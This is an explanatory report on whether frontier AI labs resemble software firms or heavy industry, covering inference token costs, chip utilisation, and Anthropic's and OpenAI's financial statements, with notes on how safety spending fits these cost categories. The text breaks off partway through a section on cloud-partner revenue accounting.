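# Are Frontier AI Labs Software Companies or Heavy Industry, and What Does That Mean for Safety Spending?

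## The question and the cost terms it depends on

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability and sell services built on them. Their largest costs, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), are skilled staff and the computing power used to train models and run them for customers. Some people who study the industry treat the labs as software companies with large computing bills, while others compare them with steelmakers, airlines or drug companies. The distinction matters for safety as well as profit, because labs pay for safety work out of the same budgets as their other work and run much of it on the same chips.

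Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows why the question is hard. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of delivering what it sold, of $2.4 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). It kept about 85 cents of each sales dollar after those costs, which is about as much as a successful software firm keeps. Yet by November 10, 2026, it had also signed purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing, totaling $900.9 billion and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

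The two figures are compatible. The $2.4 billion covers answers that customers bought over six months, while the $900.9 billion is a promise to pay for capacity over almost two decades, much of it for future customers and models. Deciding which figure is more informative about the business requires a few terms from economics and accounting.

### Terms for costs

A fixed cost does not change with the number of requests a lab serves. For example, a research team draws the same salaries in a quiet month as in a busy one. A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover, such as the electricity bill for a finished training run. A cost can be fixed without being sunk. Next year's salaries do not depend on how many requests the lab serves, but the lab can still avoid paying them by closing the team.

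Marginal cost is the added cost of serving one more request, such as the chip time and electricity needed to produce one more answer. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same chips, staff or time. Suppose a lab spends a week of chip time on safety tests when it could have sold that week's output for a profit of $2 million. The tests have an opportunity cost of $2 million, even though the lab has already paid for the chips and owes nothing more.

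Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue. A lab that sells $100 of answers and spends $30 delivering them has a gross margin of 70%. This is an average over everything the company sold, so it can differ from the margin on the next sale. Gross margin leaves out the costs of research, marketing and offices, while operating margin subtracts those costs too. A company can therefore have a healthy gross margin and a poor operating margin. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI had a gross margin of about 30% from August to December 2025 but lost money once research and development was included.

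Operating leverage is how strongly profit rises or falls when revenue does. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, fixed costs of $60 million and variable costs, which rise and fall with sales, of $20 million, leaving a profit of $20 million. If sales fall 10%, revenue drops by $10 million but costs drop by only $2 million, so profit falls 40%, to $12 million. The multiplier is 4, which is revenue minus variable costs ($80 million) divided by profit ($20 million). Financial writers often use the term for the gains when revenue grows. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes it as the ability to widen margins by growing revenue faster than costs.

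Committed capacity is computing power that a lab must pay for under contract whether or not it uses it. A lab that signs for $1 billion of computing a year for five years owes the full $5 billion even if half the chips stand idle. Such a contract makes rented computing a fixed expense rather than a flexible one. Labs have a reason to accept this obligation, since computing bought at short notice costs significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts, as Anthropic told investors in a passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

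### Terms for the work of a lab

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model before the lab sells it. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer requests. Models take in and produce text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and labs usually charge by the token. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. A customer who sends 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back therefore pays nine-tenths of a cent. This price is separate from the marginal cost, which is what Anthropic spends on chips and electricity to produce the 500 tokens.

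*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as an ongoing marginal cost. This is right for a single model but not for a company that keeps releasing new ones. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the main training run as a large expense that comes once per model generation, so a lab that releases a new generation every year pays it every year.

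Three kinds of safety work come up throughout this subject. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a lab may run one before or after release. For example, a lab might give a model several hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes. In red-teaming, testers search for ways a model can fail or be misused. A hired chemist might spend a week trying to get weapon instructions out of it. Safeguards are filters and monitors that run while a model is in use, such as a small program that scans each request and blocks those about growing dangerous viruses. Safeguards can account for much of the difference between products. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, according to Sacra, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only to customers in trusted programs.

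### Two cost patterns and three tests

The software pattern depends on copies being cheap. Nicolo (2026), in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, writes that a company can write a program once and then supply a million users for roughly what it costs to supply one. Hosting, bandwidth and payment fees remain, but they are small. The resulting gross margin is roughly 70 to 80% or more, though estimates vary a little. Nicolo gives 75 to 85%, SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026) gives 80% or more, and Sevilla and colleagues use 60 to 80% in one place and 70 to 80% in another.

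Companies in heavy industry must pay for a plant before they can sell what it makes. According to the essay *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a large integrated steel plant cost $500 million or more when small mills with electric furnaces appeared in the 1960s, while the American steelmaker Nucor built its first small mill for $6 million. An integrated plant has a limited annual capacity, and its owner counts on it to last for decades.

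Both patterns involve high fixed costs, so finding them at an AI lab does not show which pattern it follows. Low marginal costs do not show this either. An airline with a half-empty plane can carry one more passenger for very little, yet airlines are very different investments from software companies. The global airline industry made $36 billion in net profit between 1945 and 2000, a margin of 0.8%, and *AI Models Are the New Rebar* links results like these to competition that pushes prices down towards marginal cost. An airline's marginal cost also stays low only until the plane is full, when the next passenger requires another plane.

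Three tests separate the patterns better:

- What does one more unit cost, and when does the company run out of capacity to make it?
- How much capital does the company need for each dollar of yearly revenue?
- How often must it replace that capital?

Real industries differ widely in the capital they need. NYU Stern's *Margin/ ROIC by Sector (US)* (2026) lists yearly sales per dollar of invested capital for American companies as of January 2026. The reciprocals of its figures are the capital used per dollar of yearly sales, which was about 93 cents for carmakers and truckmakers, 56 cents for airlines and 26 cents for advertising companies. The return on capital is the after-tax operating margin multiplied by sales per dollar of capital. Advertising companies had a margin of 9.7% and sales of $3.85 per dollar of capital, for a return of about 37%. Carmakers and truckmakers, with a margin of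 2.4% and sales of $1.08, earned less than 3%.

For an AI lab, this test is misleading unless it counts all the capital behind the revenue, whoever owns it. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, as Tully notes with some surprise, because other companies owned most of the data centres it used. Someone still had to finance those buildings and chips, and the lab repays that money through its contracts.

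Two invented companies, a software firm and a steel mill, show how the tests work. The software firm sells a bookkeeping program, and the table lists the cost of writing it as capital, although accountants would often book that cost as a research expense.

| | Software firm | Steel mill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 million (100,000 customers at $1,000) | $1.4 billion (2 million tonnes at $700) |
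| Cost of one more unit | $50, or 5 cents per dollar of revenue | $450, or 64 cents per dollar of revenue, until the mill is full |
| Capital | $30 million to write the program | $2 billion to build the mill |
| Capital per dollar of yearly revenue | $0.30 | $1.43 |
| Life of the capital | 10 years | 25 years |
| Replacement cost, spread over that life | $3 million a year | $80 million a year |
| Other fixed costs | $65 million a year | $280 million a year |
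| Yearly profit | $27 million | $140 million |

If both lose a fifth of their sales, the software firm's profit falls to $8 million and the mill's to $40 million, a drop of about 70% for each. The mill saves far more on materials when it makes less steel, but its profit was a smaller share of sales to begin with, and the two effects nearly cancel. The two businesses therefore look alike if you compare only how much their profits swing.

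The two businesses differ in how much they must spend to grow. To serve twice as many customers, the software firm pays another $5 million a year in direct costs, and perhaps something for marketing. If the mill is already at capacity, its owner has to build a second one for another $2 billion.

The life of the capital matters just as much, and gross margin may not reflect it at all. Suppose $15 million of the software firm's other fixed costs goes on hosting contracts and customer support. Adding the $5 million that varies with customers gives a cost of revenue of $20 million and a gross margin of 80%. If competition then forces the firm to rewrite its program every year instead of every ten, replacement costs rise from $3 million to $30 million a year and the profit disappears. The gross margin is still 80%, because cost of revenue never included the cost of writing the program. A steel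 mill that needed rebuilding every five years would have to set aside $400 million a year instead of $80 million, and would lose $180 million.

### Three readings of an AI lab

On the software reading, a trained model is a file that a lab can copy for almost nothing and sell repeatedly at a high gross margin. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) fits this reading, since it lists the company under industry code 7372, prepackaged software.

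The view that frontier AI labs are heavy industry starts from the chips, buildings and power that every copy of a model needs to run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. In a comparison Peck (2026) published in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, spending on the AI build-out averages 3.6% of GDP a year, more than spending on railroads, highways or electrification did.

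A third view is that a lab resembles a pharmaceutical company, a research business that survives by replacing its products. Sevilla and colleagues suggest treating frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", and the forum post *unit economics vs the singularity* argues that labs need constant progress to hold their market share. One difference is that a patent can keep copies of a drug off the market for years, while a lab has no comparable protection against a rival's better model.

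Much of the disagreement is about how to classify training costs. SiliconANGLE observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported their profitability both with and without them. The labs resemble software companies when training is excluded and some of the most capital-intensive businesses when it is included. SiliconANGLE concludes that training has become part of the cost of goods sold. Strictly, that is wrong, because a training run costs the same whether the model then answers one request or a trillion. But if customers leave whenever a lab stops training new models, the lab can no more skip the expense than the invented software firm can skip its yearly rewrite. A lab could also fit more than one reading, passing the first test like a software firm while needing capital like a steelmaker and replacing its products faster than either.

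Safety work falls into the same categories of cost. An evaluation before release is largely a fixed cost of each model, while a safeguard that scans every request adds to marginal cost. Delaying a release has an opportunity cost, and the lab must keep paying for committed capacity in the meantime. The kind of business a lab is could therefore affect which of these costs it can easily bear. The pharmaceutical comparison suggests that these costs might be large. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that about 50 to 90% of drug research and development spending goes to quality and safety. However, drug companies must satisfy regulators before they can sell anything, so that share may reflect legal requirements more than the economics of research.

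The labs' own descriptions of their priorities may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was understating to investors how much it would pay for safety.

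## What it costs to answer one more request

A lab pays for chips by the hour and sells tokens by the million. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the chips produce in the hours the lab pays for:

> cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ millions of tokens they produce in an hour

The tokens in this formula are the ones the chips actually produce, usually fewer than they could produce at full load. Utilisation is actual output as a share of full-load output. Suppose a lab rents eight chips at $3 an hour each, or $24 an hour. At full load they produce 10,000 tokens a second, which is 36 million an hour. If customers send only enough work for 50% utilisation, the chips produce 18 million tokens an hour, and each million costs $24 ÷ 18, or about $1.33.

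The hourly cost is easy to look up. The number of tokens is harder to predict, because it depends on how the model reads and writes, how many customers share the chips and how long their conversations are.

### How chips read and write

Answering a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all of the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that prefill mainly needs arithmetic, while decode mainly needs memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory.

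Decode needs so much bandwidth because the chip must read through the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, every time it writes a token. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, reads at most 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. With a single user, the chip writes 47 tokens a second. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost almost $12.

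The arithmetic circuits are idle for most of those 21 milliseconds. Batching uses the same pass to generate a token for each of many users. With 64 users, the pass takes just as long but yields 64 tokens, and the cost drops to about 18 cents per million tokens. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gives the general rule that cost per token is inversely proportional to batch size.

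The rule stops working when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, gives the chip time needed for each token as the larger of two quantities:

> size of the model in bytes ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)
>
> 2 × number of parameters ÷ arithmetic operations per second

On an H100 the two are equal at a batch of about 300 users. Up to that point, another user adds almost nothing to the cost. Beyond it, every token needs its own share of arithmetic time, so the cost in the example stays at about 4 cents per million tokens however many users join.

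Costs in real services are not that low. Erdil's full model adds the delays of moving data between chips and assumes customers will pay more for faster answers. It predicts a cost of about 27 cents per million tokens for a language model of this size, with seven chips serving 136 users at once.

Reading tokens is cheaper than writing them, because the chip can process all the tokens in a prompt in one pass. Erdil estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity when writing (decode) and probably 50% or more when reading (prefill), so input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens. The Chinese lab DeepSeek charges exactly a third as much for input on its V4-Pro model. Its *Models & Pricing* lists peak-hour prices of $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges a fifth as much for input as for output on Sonnet 5.5.

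### Long conversations and memory

To generate each token, a chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Each user normally has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce how much cache data the chip must read per user.

Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, a model that takes up 244 gigabytes and needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache grows to 36 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it to write each new token. On H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache adds at least $6.06 per million output tokens.

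The cache also takes up space. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, and loading Mistral Large 2 leaves 396 gigabytes free. That is enough for about 1,100 conversations of 1,000 tokens, but only 11 of 100,000 tokens. Long conversations therefore rule out the large batches that made tokens cheap, in addition to making each token slower to write. Some newer designs need much less cache. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2.

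The example of eight rented chips at $24 an hour shows how much these factors matter. The outputs in the last two rows are invented, but the real effects can be just as large.

| Situation | Tokens per second at full load | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 50% | $1.33 |
| Steady demand | 10,000 | 90% | $0.74 |
| Weak demand | 10,000 | 25% | $2.67 |
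| Smaller batches, so that each user gets faster answers | 4,000 | 50% | $3.33 |
| Very long conversations | 1,000 | 50% | $13.33 |

### Measured costs

SemiAnalysis tests models on most of the major AI chips and converts the results into dollars, using its estimate of what a large cloud company pays per hour to own each chip. Its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* covers a family of Chinese models with a trillion parameters, tested with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. These are the results for Nvidia's GB200, which costs its owner an estimated $1.86 an hour. The last column divides that hourly cost by the cost per million tokens.

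| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Requests at once | Cost per million tokens | Implied tokens per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,203 | $0.058 | 32 million |
| 103 | about 167 | $0.334 | 5.6 million |
| 141 | about 27 | $0.705 | 2.6 million |

Answers that arrive about twice as fast can cost twelve times as much, because far fewer users share the chips. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Opus 4.6 ran about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Ordinary chips show a similar pattern, although some users guessed that fast mode needed special hardware. Patel and colleagues found that speeding up DeepSeek's R1 model by 2.5 times on ordinary chips raised its cost from $0.56 to about $4 per million output tokens.

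Most companies do not get the low costs in the table, which assume that the company owns its chips and keeps them fully loaded. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median posted prices for Nvidia's B300 of $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved in advance, as of early November 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the owner's cost at $2.26 an hour. A company that rents B300s on demand therefore pays about four times as much per token as one that owns them, even if both keep the chips equally busy.

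Idle hardware can erase a profit. The cloud company Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1. Assuming full utilisation, Patel and colleagues estimated that each million cost Crusoe at most $2.955, for a gross margin of at least 45%. At half utilisation, that upper estimate would double to $5.91, and at that cost Crusoe would lose money on every output token it sold.

Some speeds are unavailable at any price. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, none of the chips with results could give each user 200 tokens a second in long tasks of the kind AI agents do when running DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3, two of the largest models in the test.

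In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed data on its own serving costs, which labs rarely do. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each over 24 hours, which would have cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Each server could read about 73,700 tokens a second or write about 14,800. At that rent and those speeds, a million tokens cost about 6 cents to read and 30 cents to write.

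At its list prices for R1, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 that day, a profit of 545% on its costs. Its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, partly because it charged for only some of its services. The cost figure is also low because DeepSeek moved chips to research and training when demand dropped at night, and did not count those hours as serving costs. A company with no research to run would have had to pay for the idle chips.

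SemiAnalysis can run these tests only on models with downloadable weights, so the results don't cover Claude or GPT. For those models, the best evidence comes from company finances. For example, Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's gross margin at about 30%, based on serving costs of about $4 billion from August to December 2025.

### Three marginal costs

The formula gives an average cost. The marginal cost of one more request can be much lower or much higher, depending on whether the lab has a chip to spare.

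If a chip would otherwise sit idle, the only extra cost of answering a request is electricity. A 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a chip costs 17 cents an hour. At the slowest speed in the Kimi test, a GB300 handled about 36 million tokens an hour, so electricity costs about half a cent per million tokens. This slightly overstates the extra cost, because an idle chip also draws some power.

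If all of the lab's chips are busy but it can rent others, the extra cost is the rent. At the on-demand price of the closely related B300, a chip that handles 36 million tokens an hour costs about 26 cents per million tokens. The lab has to rent a whole chip, and often a whole server, so the first customers beyond its existing capacity are expensive to serve until more customers arrive to share the new hardware.

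If every chip is busy and the lab cannot rent another, serving one customer means turning away other work. Suppose the lab could have sold the same 36 million tokens to someone else for $1 per million. The hour then costs the lab $36 in lost sales.

| Situation | Cost of one more chip-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chip that the lab has already paid for | $0.17 in electricity | $0.005 |
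| No idle chips, but others for rent | $9.32 in rent | $0.26 |
| No idle chips and none for rent | $36 in lost sales | $1.00 |

Answering one more request on an idle chip costs little, as it would for a software company. When no chips are spare, it costs about 200 times more because the request displaces other work, much as an extra passenger on a full plane would displace another. That cost rises with the value of the displaced work, so a lab with better products faces a higher marginal cost on the same hardware. If the displaced work is training, it has no market price, and managers have to judge what a later or weaker model would cost the lab. A safety filter that runs on the same chips can therefore be nearly free at night and expensive at midday.

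For much of 2026, chips were scarce. SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though much better chips were on the market. Providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of chip, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Supply still looked tight in November, when Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 30% of H100 listings. The listings are catalogue entries, some with unknown stock, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how many chips were free.

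In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro output from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, in order "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, Beijing time. A chip's purchase cost doesn't change with the time of day, so the doubling at peak hours mostly reflects higher demand. The overall increase is weaker evidence of scarcity, because DeepSeek was also preparing to go public and had investors to satisfy.

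### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI used data up to early 2025 to track the price of models that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all these scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a slower decline. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years, a drop of about 47% a year. The rates differ partly because Epoch AI held ability constant, while the models in a price tier get better over time.

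Better chips and software made tokens cheaper. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, depending on the speed each user received. Software can matter as much. Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them in a single pass, cut the cost of running R1 at high speed on one type of chip from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Costs were still falling in late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists a 53% drop for the Chinese model GLM on Nvidia's B200 since October 2, although the cost of running it on a rival AMD chip rose 7% over a similar period.

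Prices for the best models have not fallen in the same way. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 figure combines input and output prices, but the best models clearly have not become hundreds of times cheaper. Across the whole market, prices both fell and rose during 2026. Average prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, fell about 15% in the first quarter as developers switched to cheaper models and reused more of their prompts, according to YipitData. DeepSeek's price increase followed, and by September Fortune (2026) was reporting that buyers had begun to treat tokens as an interchangeable commodity.

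Customers want finished work rather than tokens, and the number of tokens per task has changed too. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses a measure that takes both into account:

> cost per correct answer = cost per token × tokens per answer ÷ share of answers that are correct

A model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 20,000 tokens per answer and is right 80% of the time costs 2.5 cents per correct answer. A model that is equally accurate but uses only 4,000 tokens per answer costs 2 cents per correct answer, even at $4 per million tokens.

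Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the newer training methods help largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that a lab has to pay for those outputs again with every request.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold because each token was almost three times as expensive. Usually, the price per token falls while the number of tokens per task rises.

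Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This could be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. But even half that rate would be very fast, so for tasks that models can already do, falling costs have easily outweighed the added cost of longer answers.

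Customers have moved on to new tasks, such as running agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent processes its whole history at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent processes about 5 million tokens, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. At DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro, that would cost about $6.70. DeepSeek charges a thirtieth as much for text still in its cache, which cuts the bill to about 35 cents. This discount is part of why agents are affordable, but their long histories still take up memory that could otherwise serve more users.

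Use has grown faster than costs have fallen. OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on serving and hosting in 2024 and about $8.8 billion on serving in 2025, according to figures Sevilla and colleagues collected. The increase came from both more customers and more tokens per customer, so we can't tell from these figures how much was due to longer tasks. SemiAnalysis names agents as the most visible cause of the chip shortage in early 2026. It used billions of tokens itself in a single week, at an average of about $5 per million, or about $5,000 per billion.

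## What the labs' accounts show

A lab's income statement usually divides operating costs into cost of revenue, research and development (building future products), sales and marketing (finding customers), and general and administrative (expenses such as lawyers, offices and managers). Dividing them takes judgment because a lab can use the same chips to serve customers and train models at different times of day.

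Anthropic's figures come from the filings for its stock market listing. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 results, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that its contents are incomplete and may change. OpenAI is still private, but Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives its results for 2024 and 2025 from audited documents, which the Financial Times verified. Newer accounts may have to wait for OpenAI's listing, which Parekh expects in 2027 (*Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*).

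The table shows what each company spent per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's last expense line is its total costs minus the first two lines. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of revenue | 72 cents | 57 cents | 15 cents |
| Research and development | 211 cents | 147 cents | 60 cents |
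| Sales, marketing and administration | 55 cents | 56 cents | 30 cents |
| Total costs | 337 cents | 260 cents | 104 cents |
| Operating loss | 237 cents | 160 cents | 4 cents |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 85% |

Anthropic's gross margin looks like a software company's, but OpenAI's does not. Both companies lost money on operations, mainly because of research and development spending.

Other labs add little to this comparison. Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public earlier in 2026, but SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic would be the first lab of its scale to do so. Elon Musk's xAI is part of SpaceX and rents out computing as well as selling its own models. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, mentions a contract in SpaceX's filing under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month. Some of xAI's income therefore comes from renting computing to a rival, so its results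 are a poor guide to what its own models earn.

### The $9.7 billion for research

Anthropic's research figure in the table needs an explanation. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Tully puts the company's computing costs for the second quarter at $5.6 billion. The figures differ partly because Kahn's covers six months and Tully's covers three.

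But the longer period does not fully resolve the conflict. According to Sacra, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $8.9 billion for the first half, which covers serving customers as well as research, so research computing alone can't have cost $9.7 billion.

The $9.7 billion is most likely the whole research and development line, including salaries, and the table treats it that way. That leaves $4.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration, which is plausible for a company that sells heavily through partners.

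Gross margin leaves out most of Anthropic's computing expense. Even if the company's entire $2.4 billion cost of revenue was computing, $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion computing total, or 73%, went into other expense lines. Most of that $6.5 billion was presumably for research and training.

### Why the net losses are misleading

Both companies have reported net losses far larger than their operating losses. Anthropic's net loss was $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) attributes $94.3 billion of that loss to convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and similar contracts. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed to the lenders became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

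OpenAI's 2025 accounts include a similar charge of $41.55 billion, linked to its conversion to a for-profit company. The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's title refers to the net loss attributable to the company, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. The operating loss grew much less, by a factor of about 2.4, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion.

Operating results are more useful for judging what it costs to run a lab because they exclude interest and changes in the value of the company's notes. Anthropic's $2.4 billion of interest income more than covered its $1.3 billion operating loss for the nine months, but that income reflects how much money it had raised rather than how well its products sold.

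### Anthropic through the third quarter

Total computing cost is a good way to track Anthropic from quarter to quarter because it does not depend on how the company divides computing between customers and research. The first-quarter figures below are the totals minus the later quarters.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
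| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Other costs per dollar of revenue | 64 cents | 43 cents | 45 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $974 million | −$567 million |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and computing costs by $2.2 billion, or about 32 cents per extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents per extra dollar. Some of the added computing was for research, so 80 cents is not the marginal cost of serving customers. Still, the jump from 32 to 80 cents looks like what happens when a company fills its existing capacity and has to find more.

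Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. They compare it to an airline that leases planes and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full. When sales more than doubled in the second quarter, Anthropic had probably already contracted for much of the capacity it needed. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half of its computing bill.

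Anthropic blamed the operating loss on short-term computing and a $2.0 billion donation charge. It has not said exactly how much extra the short-term computing cost. But if the price was 13% higher than under long-term contracts, the extra cost would have been about $567 million, as much as the operating loss.

The donation charge has little to do with the economics of AI. It reflects Anthropic's promise to match employees' charitable gifts with company shares, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also reports an adjusted margin that excludes these charges and stock-based pay. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive short-term computing. The amended filing replaces the earlier reported figures, cited by Mowshowitz,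 of an 11% third-quarter margin on revenue of $16.8 billion.

The quarterly results may also become harder to compare. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and accounting rules treat these leases more like investments. With some kinds of lease, part of each payment counts as interest, which is not deducted from operating profit. Anthropic's operating margin could therefore improve even if it pays the same amount for its chips.

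### What cost of revenue can leave out

Companies have some freedom to decide which expenses belong in cost of revenue. For an AI lab, the choices that matter most involve free users, cloud partners, staff and safeguards.

#### Free users

A free user's request takes as much computing as the same request from a paying customer. A lab could count the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue, since the same service handles both, or as marketing, since some free users later subscribe. The choice can change the gross margin a great deal without affecting total profit.

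Zitron's figures don't show directly where OpenAI puts these costs, but its payments to Microsoft, its main computing supplier, offer some clues. In 2025, OpenAI recorded these payments under four headings:

| Expense line | Paid to Microsoft | Share of the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Research and development | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | $527 million | 9% |
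| General and administrative | $42 million | 3% |

If OpenAI had classified most of its free use as marketing, the sales and marketing payments would probably have been larger than $527 million. Even if that whole amount paid for free users, moving it into cost of revenue would lower OpenAI's 2025 gross margin only from 43% to 39%. More of the cost of free use could be in payments to other suppliers or in research and development.

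OpenAI may record some of its serving costs outside cost of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues put its 2025 serving costs at $8.8 billion, which is $1.3 billion more than its entire audited cost of revenue. Either that estimate was too high or OpenAI assigned some serving costs to other lines.

If OpenAI includes most of the cost of serving free users in cost of revenue, its margin on paying customers is higher than the overall 43%. For example, if free users accounted for a third of the $7.5 billion, serving paying customers would have cost $5 billion, for a margin of 62%.

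#### Cloud partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a share of the money. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay as revenue and the partners' share as a sales and marketing cost. American accounting rules allow this, but it raises Anthropic's gross margin.

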